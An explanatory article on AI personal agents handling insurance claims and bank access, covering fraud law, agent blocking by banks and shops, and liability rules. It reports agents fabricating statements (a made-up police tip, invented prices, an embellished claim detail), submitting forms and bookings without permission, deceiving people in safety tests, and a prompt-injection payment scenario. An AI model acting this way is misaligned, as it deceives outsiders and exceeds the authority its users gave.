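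- **The embellishment.** The letter asks for the correct $700, but adds that Ana took the laptop to the repair shop the same evening. She went three days later, and nothing in her policy depends on the date.

The insurer would lose $200 if it paid either of the first two claims, and nothing if it paid the third. Legally, it also matters what the claimant knew.

Insurance law in the United States varies by state, but many home and renters' policies share wording from the Insurance Services Office, an industry body. Its standard "concealment or fraud" condition removes coverage if an insured person, before or after a loss, intentionally conceals or misrepresents a material fact, engages in fraudulent conduct or makes false statements relating to the insurance. Courts generally require an intent to deceive, so Ana should be able to correct the claim and receive $700 if she missed the refund,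 but could lose the $700 as well as the extra $200 if she hid it.

She could also face prosecution. Section 550 of California's Penal Code makes it a crime to knowingly present a false insurance claim, or to conceal an event that affects the amount of a payment, such as a $200 refund. New York's Penal Law covers anyone who, knowingly and with intent to defraud, presents a claim containing materially false information or causes someone else to present it. Having an agent send the letter would be a weak defence if she had told it what to leave out.

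Under section 12 of the United Kingdom's Insurance Act 2015, an insurer doesn't have to pay any of a fraudulent claim, including the honest part, and can recover what it has already paid on it. The insurer can also end the policy from the date of the fraudulent act and keep the premiums. The Act leaves the definition of fraud to the courts.

In *Versloot Dredging v HDI Gerling* (2016), the UK Supreme Court decided how to treat lies that embellish a valid insurance claim. Water had flooded a cargo ship's engine room, and the owners claimed about €3.2 million. Their manager told the insurers that the crew had heard an alarm but had blamed it on the ship's rolling. The trial judge found that he had been reckless about whether this was true. The insurers owed the money whether or not an alarm had sounded, yet the lower courts rejected the whole claim because of the lie.

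The Supreme Court ruled for the owners by four to one. The majority held that a lie doesn't forfeit a claim if the insured person would have been entitled to the same payment without it. They thought it too harsh for someone to lose millions over a lie that made no difference. Lord Mance, who dissented, worried that this left claimants with little to lose by lying. Both arguments apply to agents, because forfeiture would punish Ana severely for one evening her agent made up, but without it the makers of agents have less reason to prevent such inventions.

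American courts can be stricter. In *Fine v. Bellefonte Underwriters* (1984), a federal appeals court applying New York law held that a false statement is material if it concerns a subject relevant to the insurer's investigation at the time, even if the truth turns out to be harmless. If the insurer was trying to establish when the laptop failed, the repair date could matter.

| What Ana knowingly approves | Under a typical US policy | Under UK law |
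|---|---|---|
| A claim for $900 with the refund hidden | She may lose the whole claim and face prosecution | She loses the whole claim, and the insurer may end the policy |
| A claim for $700 with an invented repair date | She may lose the whole claim if the date mattered to the investigation | She keeps the $700 |

An agent whose only goal was the largest payout could find that lying pays. If discovery means that Ana gets nothing, and p is the chance of discovery, hiding the refund brings in an average of

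(1 − p) × $900

An honest letter recovers $700 for Ana. A dishonest letter that claims $900, and recovers nothing if the insurer detects the lie, has a higher expected payout whenever the chance of detection is below 2/9, or about 22%. This calculation leaves out prosecution, cancellation of the policy, and the fact that Ana isn't entitled to the extra $200. "Get as much as you can" is therefore a bad instruction, because it can favor lying. Ana should ask her agent to recover what she is owed under the policy.

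### Whose knowledge counts?

Suppose Ana has forgotten the refund, and the log shows that her agent opened the notice before claiming $900. The notice was in the model's context, but no person knew that the letter was false. It is unclear whether anyone has committed fraud.

Li cites the legal scholars Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, who argue that because AI agents lack intentions, the law assigns responsibility to the people or companies behind them. This helps decide who must answer for a mistake, but it doesn't make Ana dishonest.

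If Ana had hired a human representative who knew about the refund, a court might well treat his knowledge as hers. The argument for extending this to software is that users could otherwise avoid responsibility by telling an agent to claim the highest figure and deliberately not checking how it got there. The argument against is that Ana would be treated as knowing every fact in the 40,000 messages her agent had searched, which would put her at greater legal risk with a thorough agent than with a careless one.

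Singapore's Court of Appeal took a different approach in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), where trading software had exchanged cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate. To decide whether one side had known of the other's mistake, the court looked at the programmer's state of mind, since the software did only what he had written it to do. A language model is much less predictable than that program. The engineers who trained Ana's agent knew nothing about her laptop, so a court would learn little about this letter by asking what they knew.

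English law has an older test that seems to suit the problem better. Since *Derry v Peek* (1889), a person commits fraud by making a statement that she knows is false, doesn't believe, or makes without caring whether it is true. Carelessness alone is not enough. If Ana approves the letter after a quick look and honestly believes it, she is careless at worst. If she tells the agent to claim $900 and not to show her anything about refunds, she is much closer to fraud.

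Ana's position also changes when she finds out about the refund. In *Agapitos v Agnew* (2002), Lord Justice Mance explained that a claim made honestly can become fraudulent if the claimant learns that it is exaggerated and keeps pressing it. An agent that discovers the refund after sending the letter should therefore tell Ana immediately and draft a correction, rather than send another reminder asking for $900.

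The approval screen becomes evidence of what Ana knew. If the screen showed "No refund found" and listed the searches, the log supports her account that she relied on the agent. If it showed the $200 refund and she approved a claim that left it out, she will have trouble saying she didn't know about it.

### What agents have told other people

Public evidence of an agent filing a false insurance claim is lacking, but agents have made false statements to other organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude submitted sensitive forms on real websites when it shouldn't have. Anthropic says the cases it has found so far had minimal real-world effects.

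On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 was working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it came to one about an unsolved homicide and submitted a form to the Philadelphia police. Geo News' *Anthropic discloses fake murder tip to police among new rogue AI incidents* (2026) reports that the model claimed to recall "seeing someone matching the description" near a street named on the page. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, the page contained no description of a suspect.

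The model's instructions ruled out steps such as logging in, but they didn't rule out submitting a form. Anthropic interprets the transcript as showing that the model was producing example content and wasn't trying to deceive anyone. The police department says its system flagged the tip as spam and no investigator received it. The department objected to an AI system presenting a made-up account as the memory of someone with knowledge of a homicide. Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, more than two months after the model sent it.

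The embellishment in Ana's letter would have much the same form. The sentence is plausible and reads like a person's memory, but the document given to the model doesn't support it. A model may add such a detail because convincing letters usually contain one. Pennsylvania's law on false reports to the police applies to "a person" who claims to give information he knows he doesn't have, and that knowledge is awkward to establish when a model adds the detail.

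Agents can also go wrong when submitting a form. Search Engine Journal reports that Haiku 4.5, told to stop before the final step of a form, submitted it several times because it expected another confirmation page. An unreleased research model submitted a real government form after the practice copy failed to load or the model accidentally closed it. A State Department spokesman said Anthropic's agents had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public website, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police*. All were incomplete, so the department didn't process them.

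If Ana asks the agent to fill in the claim form on her insurer's website and let her check it before it is filed, the agent may have to guess which button submits it. "Continue" might open a summary or file the claim. It would be safer for the agent to prepare the answers without access to the live form, or to hand Ana the browser before clicking any button that could submit it.

Ordinary users have run into false statements too. In the Reuters investigation that covered Muse's access to Signal, carried in The Straits Times' *Not a-Muse-d! As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent*, Meta employees also reported that Muse had made up prices for products they bought, which cost them money. One employee said it had booked a non-refundable Airbnb stay without permission. In an insurance claim, an invented price would be included in the amount claimed.

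The Philadelphia tip looks like careless invention, but in other tests agents deceived outsiders to reach a goal. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that models in British safety tests, with safeguards reduced, created fake online identities as part of an attempt to manipulate people. In an earlier review of hacking incidents, Anthropic identified a recurring "recklessness", a willingness to take harmful actions in narrow pursuit of a task. These tests involved hacking, which is very different from writing a letter about a laptop, and they don't show how often a personal agent would lie for its user. They do give reason to think that telling an agent to "win this claim" without setting limits is risky.

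### When the agent bargains

The insurer may answer with a lower offer, which the agent has to negotiate. *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) had AI buyers and sellers bargain over real consumer products. Users with more capable models got better deals, but some agents overspent or accepted unreasonable terms, which would have cost their users money. If insurers and customers both used agents, the outcome of a claim could depend partly on who paid for the better model.

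Aggression isn't clearly the best approach either. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro et al., 2025) examined more than 180,000 negotiations between agents designed by competition entrants. Warm agents did better overall, although dominant ones were good at claiming a larger share of the value. The scenarios didn't include real insurers, which also have to follow policy terms and fraud rules. Still, the results give little reason to let an agent start a dispute on its own in the hope of repeating the Lemonade user's luck.

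Ana's agent has less to bargain over than these agents did. The $700 is calculated from the terms of her policy, so its best argument is the documents behind each figure. Bargaining matters more when a loss is hard to value, such as damage to an old sofa. Even then, the agent needs authority for a particular offer.

### The insurer's side

An insurer may have good reasons to be suspicious of a letter from an AI agent. If agents automatically appealed every denial, appeals would rise from fewer than two per 1,000 marketplace claims to about 200. Some would correct real mistakes, but staff would have to read them all, and weak appeals could delay strong ones.

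Fabricated evidence is another problem. Allianz UK said that cases involving doctored images and documents rose by 300% between 2021–22 and 2022–23, before today's image models were available. Anyone can now produce a convincing receipt for a laptop that never existed. The insurer can't judge Ana's honesty by the quality of her letter, so it may ask for the original email or contact the shop.

Such questions aren't always unfair, though they can feel like stalling to someone waiting for money. In one UK case, a customer complained about Lemonade's handling of his claim. The Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between consumers and financial firms, decided against him after its investigator found that the company's enquiries weren't unreasonable. An agent that treats every question as an attempt to avoid payment will give its user bad advice.

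Insurers also use automation. Lemonade says it handles about 40% of claims instantly, after running dozens of anti-fraud algorithms, and passes the rest to its staff. According to the company's annual report for 2025, cited in Dimension Labs' *Lemonade Insurance Analysis*, AI takes 96% of first reports of a loss and resolves roughly 55% of claims without human involvement. The 40% and 55% figures may cover different periods or rest on different definitions of a handled claim. If the insurer approves the claim quickly, a human may never read Ana's letter.

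A false statement to a machine can still be fraud. The Fraud Act 2006, which applies in England, Wales and Northern Ireland, covers false representations submitted to a system that can respond without human intervention. Someone who dishonestly uploads a fake receipt can't argue in defence that no human read it.

Automated decisions can also be wrong in the insurer's favour. Friedman's dispute began partly with a billing code that Aetna said was typical of cosmetic procedures, so a reviewer who looked mainly at the code could easily have missed the medical reason for the operation. Since 2025, California has required that a qualified clinician, not AI alone, make any decision by a health insurer to deny care as medically unnecessary. That rule wouldn't help with a laptop claim, but Ana can ask for a person to review a refusal, and her agent can make that request easier by identifying the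 disputed figure or clause.

### What the agent may do alone

Most of the useful work in a claim happens before anything reaches the insurer. An agent can read the policy, check the arithmetic, compare a refusal with the clause it cites and track the deadlines without committing Ana to anything. She needs to make the decision herself when a step states something as fact in her name, gives up a right, or puts pressure on someone.

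| Step | What the agent may do alone | What needs Ana |
|---|---|---|
| Statements of fact | Draft them, with the source beside each one | Approval of every new or changed statement |
| Settlement | Check an offer against the policy and explain the difference | Accepting, refusing or making an offer |
| Threats | Nothing | Approval of the exact words, if she wants to send a warning at all |
| Complaints | Find the right body, note its deadline and assemble the documents | The decision to complain, and the text |
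| Legal steps | Track time limits and prepare a file for a lawyer | Hiring a lawyer, making a formal legal demand or going to court |

Statements of fact need the most care because many look harmless. The agent should mark any sentence it can't trace to a document or to something Ana told it. Ana would then see that "She took it to the repair shop the same evening" has no source, and could delete it. Many American home policies require a signed and sworn proof of loss if the insurer asks for one. The agent can fill in the figures, but Ana has to swear to them herself.

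Threats in a claim letter can be false or even illegal. "I have instructed a lawyer" is false if Ana hasn't. In California, demanding money while threatening to accuse someone of a crime can amount to extortion, even if the person making the threat is owed the money. An agent trained on thousands of angry complaint letters may easily write threats like these. Ana can usually tell the insurer that she will complain to a regulator, but only if she means it.

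A complaint brings in an outside body and may contain statements the insurer will dispute. Waiting too long can also hurt the customer. In the UK, an insurer normally has eight weeks to give its final answer to a complaint, and the customer then has six months to go to the ombudsman. The agent should warn Ana well before such a deadline and have the papers ready.

Ana may be ill or travelling when the insurer sets a deadline. She can prepare for this by approving a fixed message in advance, as with the weekly request for news, such as "Please allow 14 more days for a reply." The agent should be able to send it once, then tell her it has. If the insurer refuses the extension, the agent still can't invent an answer to meet the deadline.

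### How Ana's claim ends

Ana's agent finds both the receipt and the refund notice, and she approves a letter asking for $700. On 20 January, the insurer offers her $500. It seems to have taken the net price of $1,200 and subtracted the refund again:

$1,400 − $200 − $200 − $500 = $500

The agent notices the difference and tells Ana about the offer. She is at work and types "OK". She might mean that she accepts, that she has read the message, or that the agent should sort it out. If the agent treats her reply as acceptance, she loses $200. If it treats the reply as an order to fight the offer, it repeats the mistake in the Lemonade story. The agent may know from an old conversation that she would settle for $500, but that doesn't give it authority to accept.

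So the agent shows her the arithmetic and asks whether she wants to accept $500 or send a correction. She chooses the correction. In the letter she approves, the agent points out that the insurer appears to have deducted the refund twice, attaches the receipt and refund notice again, and asks for the remaining $200. The letter contains no threat and doesn't describe how upset she has been. An employee checks the figures, and the insurer pays her $700.

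## Must banks, shops and insurers accept the agent, and who pays for its mistakes?

Ana's insurer replied to her agent's letters because they came from her email address. It could instead have insisted on a phone call with Ana, or blocked the agent from its website. Ana can authorize the agent to act for her, but the insurer still chooses which software it will deal with and on what terms.

American law generally lets a business decide whether to deal with an AI agent. If Ana gave her sister a power of attorney, courts in many states could order a bank to honour it, but Ana can't give one to software. A business that refuses the agent still owes Ana whatever it owed her before. If the insurer won't deal with the agent, she can send the same letter herself to claim the $700 it owes her.

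### Who blocked agents in autumn 2026

Meta's launch of Muse in September set off most of the new restrictions. The National Law Review lists how four US financial firms responded, and Digital Trends covers Amazon's block. Insurify, an insurance marketplace, also blocked Muse (Hemenway, *Online Insurance Marketplace Insurify Blocks Meta's Personal AI Agent Muse*, 2026). By December, some insurers were letting AI agents shop for coverage, according to PYMNTS's *Insurers Let AI Agents Shop for Coverage on Their Own Terms* (2026).

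| Company | What it did | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | On 13 October, said outside agents may not act in customers' accounts | Reading data such as balances through Plaid and similar providers |
| Citigroup | On 16 October, said outside agents may not log in or make transactions | Limited reading through some approved providers |
| Charles Schwab | On 16 October, said it blocks unauthorised agents trying to move money, 10 to 20 times a week | It is building connections for reading only |
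| Wells Fargo | Wrote new terms, effective 24 November | Agents may act at the customer's risk, but the bank can block them |
| Amazon | Blocked Muse in September | Nothing for Muse without Amazon's permission |
| Insurify | Blocked Muse on 23 September, then opened its marketplace to personal agents by 3 December | Comparing quotes and shopping for cover |
| Lemonade | Was preparing built-in support for personal agents in December | Not yet launched |

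Amazon complained that Muse was using its site without permission and without identifying itself as an AI agent. Delta and Yelp have also shut agents out. The retailer Target takes an approach closer to Wells Fargo's. Its terms treat an agent's purchases as authorised by the customer, according to Black Enterprise's *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes* (2026).

Insurify, a website for comparing insurance quotes, objected that Muse showed the price of each policy but left out details such as the deductible, the coverage limits and the legal disclosures. Suppose one policy costs $40 a month with a $2,000 deductible, and another costs $50 with a $500 deductible. The first looks better on a list of prices, but it would have paid Ana nothing for her laptop. Insurify had no general objection to AI, and had launched an app inside ChatGPT early in the year. Hemenway reports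 that it would hold any agent to the same standard and was willing to work with Meta.

The later opening fits that position, though it doesn't show that Muse is back. It also concerns buying insurance. An insurer may accept an agent that buys a policy for a new customer but refuse one that files a claim, so Lemonade's plans will matter to someone like Ana only if they include claims.

### What the banks have confirmed

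On 22 October, Axios cited unnamed sources in reporting that banks had found AI agents inside customers' accounts, and that some appeared to act independently of their users' instructions. The banks' policies are much better documented than the agents' behaviour.

Citigroup, JPMorgan Chase and Schwab have stated their restrictions publicly. Gulf News notes that Reuters separately confirmed with two people that major banks were blocking agents, but the claims that agents had exceeded their instructions and had phoned the banks' call centres came from Axios. A Morgan Stanley spokesperson told Axios that the bank had not seen rogue agents on its platforms. Gulf News found no confirmed report of a customer losing money.

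Many of these agents had logged in with passwords that customers gave them. A banking source told Reuters that a bank can't automatically call this unauthorised activity if the account holder shared the login voluntarily. A bank may also struggle to tell an agent that disobeyed from one that followed an instruction the bank never saw. If Ana told her agent to phone the bank about a refund, the call centre would get an unexpected call from an AI system.

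### The case for keeping agents out

If Ana shares her password with the agent, the bank can't tell the agent from her or see what limits she set. The National Law Review adds that sharing credentials defeats multi-factor authentication, which assumes that whoever presents the second proof of identity is the customer. Criminals can also pose as legitimate agents, and a bank that gets used to automated logins will find it harder to recognise an attack.

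A fault in a popular agent could affect all its users at once, whereas a careless human helper endangers one customer. JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, made a similar point, according to Business Today's *US banks clamp down on transactional AI tools*: "You don't want rogue agents, and there could be thousands of them."

The bank would then have to deal with complaints from customers who want their money back, even though it didn't choose the agent, can't test it and has no contract with its maker. A bank can reasonably refuse a risk it can't measure or control, especially while the law on liability is unclear. Shops face the same problem with returns. TSG's *Agentic AI Raises Liability Issues* reports that Mike Lozanoff, who runs merchant services at JPMorgan, said it isn't clear who has to put things right when an agent buys something nobody asked for.

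Insurify's complaint is different because it applies even to an agent that makes no mistakes and never leaks a password. Regulators require insurers to tell buyers certain things, and an agent that leaves them out removes a protection the buyer may not know she had.

### The case for letting them in

Ana may already let an accountant or a relative help with her money. The case for letting software help too is that the records are about her, the money is hers, and she has given permission. For someone who is ill, has poor eyesight or works two jobs, an agent may be the only help available. A company that benefits when customers overlook a refund or miss a deadline is a poor judge of whether they should have an agent.

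Besides the security risk, banks could lose money if agents move customers' idle cash every night to whichever account pays most. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, compared checking accounts that pay about 0.1% with alternatives that pay 3.3–5%. On $10,000, that is $10 a year in interest compared with $330–500. The National Law Review cited an estimate that this could cost banks $47 billion a year.

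Some banks are building the same service themselves. The Paypers reports that JPMorgan is piloting Smart Cash, a tool that forecasts a customer's cash flow and moves money to earn a better return. The security argument may still hold, since a bank can test and supervise its own tool. But a bank could also use that argument to keep out a competitor, and customers can't easily tell when it is doing so.

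The investor David Sacks argues that most of what Axios described was customers sharing their logins, which may break a bank's terms but isn't a cyberattack. In The Blaze's *Banks warn customers* (2026), he recommends that banks support agents directed by their users, and points to American Express, which Muse users can connect through an authorised link and later disconnect. He also accepts read-only access as a sensible interim step and thinks full access with a user's credentials needs caution, so his position is closer to the banks' than the public argument suggests.

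The strongest objection to a complete block is that customers who can't connect an agent safely may give it their passwords, which is the behaviour the banks fear. A bank that wants to end password sharing has to offer another way for agents to do at least some of the same tasks.

### Amazon against Perplexity

In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity over Comet, a browser with an agent that can shop while logged in as the user. Amazon argued that Perplexity disguised the agent as an ordinary person's browser and ignored requests to stop. Perplexity argued that an agent acting for a user has the same right to visit the shop as the user, and that Amazon wanted to protect the advertising it shows to human shoppers.

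American computer-crime law forbids entering a computer system without authorisation, so the dispute is about who can authorise an agent. An earlier case, *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), supports Amazon's position. A company had used Facebook members' accounts with their consent, and a federal appeals court held that this consent was no longer enough once Facebook had told the company to stay out.

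In March 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco ordered Perplexity to keep its agent, Comet, out of customers' password-protected Amazon accounts. She found strong evidence that Comet entered with the users' permission but without Amazon's. Later that month the federal appeals court put her order on hold, which let Comet continue. Both orders were preliminary, so neither settles whether a shop can exclude a customer's agent. If Amazon's view prevails, any company could legally bar a customer's chosen agent from the customer's account by sending the agent's maker a letter.

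### The right to one's own bank data

Bank customers have a somewhat stronger claim. Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act, passed in 2010, requires financial firms to give consumers information about their accounts on request. The Act defines "consumer" to include an agent or representative acting for an individual, so agent makers can argue that banks must give them this information too.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which is responsible for the rule, wrote detailed requirements in October 2024. Banks would have had to give third parties authorised by customers free access to data through a dedicated interface. The aim was to end screen scraping, in which a company logs in with the customer's password and copies what it finds. According to American Banker's *JPMorganChase reaches deal to charge Plaid for customer data*, data companies commonly did this before banks began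 signing agreements with them around 2018.

The rule has not taken effect. Bank trade groups sued on the day it came out, and a federal court in Kentucky blocked enforcement. The first deadline, 1 April 2026, passed without being enforced. In August 2026 the CFPB sent a revised proposal to the White House office that reviews regulations, and the National Law Review reports that the final version is still to come.

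That revision will have to settle who counts as a consumer's representative and whether banks may charge for access. The CFPB has asked whether "representative" should cover only those who owe the consumer a duty of loyalty, as a trustee does. Under that test, a bank might have to answer the agent's requests only if the agent's maker had to put Ana's interests ahead of its own.

Meanwhile, banks have begun to set prices for access to customer data. Payment Expert's *JPMorgan Chase to charge fintechs for customer data access* (2025) describes the bank's agreements with Plaid, Yodlee, Morningstar and Akoya, the intermediaries behind more than 95% of requests for JPMorgan customers' data. An agent's access to Ana's balance may therefore depend on a fee she never sees.

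Even a generous rule under section 1033 would cover only financial information. It wouldn't require a bank to let an agent make transfers, or give Ana a right to have software use an online shop or file a claim. In the European Union, by contrast, banks have had to let licensed companies start payments for customers who consent since 2018, although the customer usually has to confirm the payment with her bank. An agent's maker would need such a licence or a licensed partner.

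### Read-only access as the compromise

While the rule is in dispute, banks and agent makers are converging on a compromise in which the agent may read account data through a bank-approved connection but may not move money. TechRadar's *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers* reports that Google and Anthropic have introduced read-only tools to help people understand their spending.

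Schwab plans to build its connection with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking AI applications to outside tools. IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts* explains that the protocol doesn't make a connection read-only. Schwab has to impose that limit itself, by refusing any request to start a transaction. The limit belongs on Schwab's side because a mistaken or deceived agent can't remove it there.

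A read-only connection would have been enough for Ana to learn when her $200 refund arrived. It also removes the need for a password and lets the bank see that a request came through a third party. If something goes wrong, the bank can cut off that connection without locking Ana out of her account.

But the agent can't pay a bill, dispute a charge or cancel a transfer that it notices is wrong, and those jobs are what make a personal agent more useful than a spending chart. Read-only access also doesn't limit how much the agent reads, so it can still see Ana's pharmacy and rent payments, and an agent with access to her email could send the details to others. And since the compromise applies to banks, it doesn't help with an insurer whose only claims form is behind a customer login.

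Banks could add a middle option in which the agent prepares a payment and the customer approves it in the bank's app. IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts* reports that Bank of America is working with AI providers to make sure a human authorises money leaving an account. The bank would show the payee and the amount on its own screen, where a deceived agent couldn't alter them, but the customer would still have to read them.

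Wells Fargo already has finer controls for human helpers. Its *Online Access Agreement* (May 2026 version) lets a customer appoint a delegate with a separate username and choose between permission to view the account and to make transactions. The bank can then tell the two people apart and remove one person's access. An AI agent with its own login and a spending limit would fit the same model. The main obstacle is that banks haven't decided to offer it.

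Meta is developing a protocol called Poppy to tell companies when a personal agent is acting for a customer. That would answer Amazon's complaint about agents that don't identify themselves, but a company could use the same signal to block all personal agents. JPMorgan Chase's *Terms of use* already require agents to label their traffic "clearly and deterministically" and to answer truthfully when asked whether they are human. The security company PromptArmor cites these terms in *How vendors deflect liability for AI risk* as an example of conditions that are very difficult or impossible to meet.

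### When the agent's act counts as the user's

Once a bank, shop or insurer accepts an agent, someone has to be responsible for what it does. With a human representative, courts look at two kinds of authority. Actual authority is what Ana told her brother he could do. Apparent authority is what the other side could reasonably believe he was allowed to do, based on Ana's own conduct. If she told a shop that her brother buys things for her, she may have to pay for his purchases over $100 even if she had privately set that as his limit.

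Software doesn't fit that scheme easily. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law from 2006, treats a computer program as a tool of the person who uses it. A person can't usually escape a contract by saying that her tool behaved unexpectedly. On this view, Ana has less protection when her AI agent does more than she allowed than when her brother does, because a tool, unlike her brother, has no authority to exceed.

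The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), which every US state except New York has adopted, reaches a similar result for contracts. It defines an electronic agent as an automated tool that acts without a person's review. Two such agents can form a contract even if no human knew about it at the time. If Ana's agent accepts the insurer's $500 offer, she can't reject the deal merely because software accepted it.

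The same principle applies to businesses. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a passenger because its website chatbot had given them wrong information about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements.

Under UETA, an individual who makes a mistake while dealing with a company's automated system can undo the transaction if the system gave her no chance to prevent or correct the mistake. She has to report it promptly, follow reasonable instructions for returning what she received, and not have benefited from it. If Ana types 11 instead of 1 on a shop's website, and the site takes the order without a confirmation page, she can probably cancel it.

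The law is much less clear if her agent orders the 11 laptops. The Act refers to an error "made by the individual", and Ana typed nothing. She could argue that if the agent is her tool when it forms the contract, its error is also hers under the Act. The shop could answer that the drafters wanted to protect people from typing errors, and that an agent's maker can build in its own check. A confirmation page would defeat her claim even if the agent clicked through it in a fraction of a second. Ana would then have to rely on the ordinary law of mistake, which helps most when the other side knew or should have known that something was wrong.

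The European Law Institute, an independent body that drafts model laws, proposed more balanced rules for consumers in its 2025 *Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants for Consumer Contracts*. These rules, too, start by attributing the assistant's actions to the consumer, since businesses would otherwise avoid dealing with assistants. In return, businesses shouldn't put up unjustified barriers to assistants or manipulate them, and suppliers should disclose conflicts of interest and let users set the assistant's limits. The rules are only proposals, so Ana couldn't enforce them in court. But they would make the consumer responsible for her assistant and also give her a fair chance to use it, whereas the American banks have treated those questions separately.

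The 2024 model law on automated contracting from the United Nations' commercial law commission includes a useful exception. A business can't rely on a system's action if the customer couldn't reasonably have expected it and the business knew, or should have known, this. The exception might cover an order for 11 laptops to a private flat, but it wouldn't cover an order for one laptop in the wrong colour.

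### What the banks' terms add

Banks have written into their contracts that an agent's acts count as the customer's own. JPMorgan Chase's *Digital Services Agreement* (2026) already had a section on AI agents in its 18 March version, before Muse was released to the public, although press reports date the bank's change to 27 October 2026 and the National Law Review describes an update effective on 1 January 2027. Under the agreement, the bank will treat an agent's instructions "as if they were taken by you personally". The customer is also responsible if the agent misinterprets her or "exceeds the authority you gave it".

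Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026) summarises the bank's terms of 24 November, under which requests made through an AI tool "may be treated as if they came directly from you". The full section is stricter, according to Realtid's *Bankerna*: the bank doesn't check an agent's authority or monitor its transactions, and the customer has to withdraw the agent's permission in time, keep proof of the withdrawal, and produce it if the bank asks.

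Wells Fargo appeared to be the first bank to tie liability to proof that the agent's permission was revoked, according to the trade paper American Banker, cited by Realtid. But JPMorgan's March agreement contains a very similar demand, so the idea is older than the autumn's announcements. A Wells Fargo spokesperson gave the fair reason that customers can withdraw an agent's permission outside the bank's systems, where the bank can't see it. Ana should therefore tell both the bank and the agent when she withdraws permission, and save a record of each message.

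Citi's new terms go further, leaving the customer with the loss even if the AI tool leaks her login or is hacked. They don't apply to Citi's own AI tools, so her risk depends partly on whose agent she uses.

These clauses put the whole loss on the person who probably understands the agent least. Kacy Kim, a marketing professor at Bryant University, observed that consumers approve goals but not every click. A bank can reply that it approved neither. Both are right, so the discussion of who pays should include the agent's maker, which these contracts leave out.

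### Does Regulation E protect the user?

A contract can't remove rights that federal law guarantees. Regulation E, which implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978, limits a consumer's loss from unauthorised transfers out of a bank account. If a thief steals Ana's password and she reports it within two business days of finding out, she loses at most $50. If she waits longer, she can lose up to $500, and more if she ignores a bank statement for over 60 days. The bank has to show that a disputed transfer was authorised, and it can't raise these limits by contract or because she was careless.

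The protection covers only unauthorised transfers, and the definition of these is unfavourable to people who use agents. A transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the consumer started it without actual authority and the consumer got no benefit from it. But the regulation excludes transfers by a person to whom the consumer gave the "access device", meaning a way into the account such as a card or a code. Wells Fargo counts a username and password as an access device. In an example from the official commentary, a consumer gives a card to a relative or co-worker, who takes more than she allowed. She bears the full loss unless she had already told the bank that this person no longer had permission.

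An AI agent isn't a person under the regulation, so there are two main ways to read the rule. Either the agent is Ana's tool and she started the transfer herself, or the agent's maker started it and she gave the maker her password. Both readings make it hard for her to recover money that her agent sent by mistake.

Engadget's *Unauthorized AI agents are reportedly already accessing US bank accounts* concludes that users would be highly unlikely to get their money back. That is a fair prediction when an agent that holds the user's password makes a mistake, but it is too broad for theft. If criminals break into the maker's servers and use Ana's password, she has a good argument that the $50 and $500 limits on her liability still apply, whatever Citi's terms say, because she never gave the criminals her password.

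Prompt injection falls between the two. A criminal who hides an instruction in an email can get the agent to use Ana's password without ever holding it himself. Ana could argue that the criminal started the transfer by fraud, which is what Congress wanted to protect people against. The bank could answer that only the agent entered the account, and that Ana had let it in. The rule's drafters didn't have to consider a helper that a stranger could redirect. In *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* (Hill, 2026), lawyers predict that agents will test the limits of consumer protection law in court.

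### An unintended $2,000 transfer

Suppose the leak from Ana's dishwasher also ruined her kitchen floor, and a builder has quoted $2,000 to replace it. She has given her agent her bank password. She asks, "Can I afford the new floor?" The agent treats her question as an instruction, accepts the quote and sends the builder the money.

Who bears the loss at first depends on details that may look minor to her.

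| What happened | Unauthorised under Regulation E? | Who probably bears the loss at first |
|---|---|---|
| The agent misread her question | Probably not, since she gave it the password | Ana |
| The agent did so after she had told the bank that it no longer had permission | Yes, unless she benefits from the payment | The bank |
| A thief stole her password from the agent's maker and sent the money | Probably | The bank, apart from $50, or up to $500 if she reports it late |
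| A hostile email made the agent pay a stranger | Unsettled | Ana, unless she persuades the bank or a court |
| The agent prepared the payment and she approved it in the bank's app | No | Ana |

In the first case, Ana should contact the builder before anyone else. If he hasn't bought materials or started work, he may return the money. If he refuses, he can argue that her agent accepted his quote and that he was entitled to rely on that acceptance, since nothing about the payment looked odd. If he has laid the floor, she has received something for the $2,000, which weakens any claim that she lost all of it.

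She should also tell the bank immediately. The bank might be able to stop a payment that is still pending, and her notice ends the agent's authority for later transfers. She shouldn't count on a refund, because under JPMorgan's terms the bank's records of her instructions are binding unless they contain an obvious error. Here they would correctly show an order for $2,000. She could use her agent's log to prove that she had only asked a question, but that would help her more against the agent's maker than the bank.

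JPMorgan Chase requires individual arbitration for most disputes under the agreement unless the customer opts out within 60 days of accepting it. Customers can still go to small claims court, which can usually hear a $2,000 dispute. Many such cases may therefore never produce a published ruling, so the law will stay uncertain for longer.

That leaves the agent's maker, whose system mistook a question for an order. Ana's rights against it depend largely on its terms of use, and software companies usually limit their liability. OpenAI's general terms, for example, have long capped it at the greater of $100 or what the user paid in the previous 12 months. Under such a cap, a user who pays $20 a month could recover at most $240 of a $2,000 loss, unless a court or a consumer law set the cap aside.

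Other laws offer limited help. Product liability law in the United States mostly covers injury and property damage, and courts often reject claims for purely financial loss. The European Union's new product liability rules, which apply to products sold from 9 December 2026, explicitly include software but don't cover purely financial loss either. Since January 2026, a California law has barred companies that develop or use AI from defending themselves by saying that the system acted autonomously, though the maker could still deny that it was at fault.

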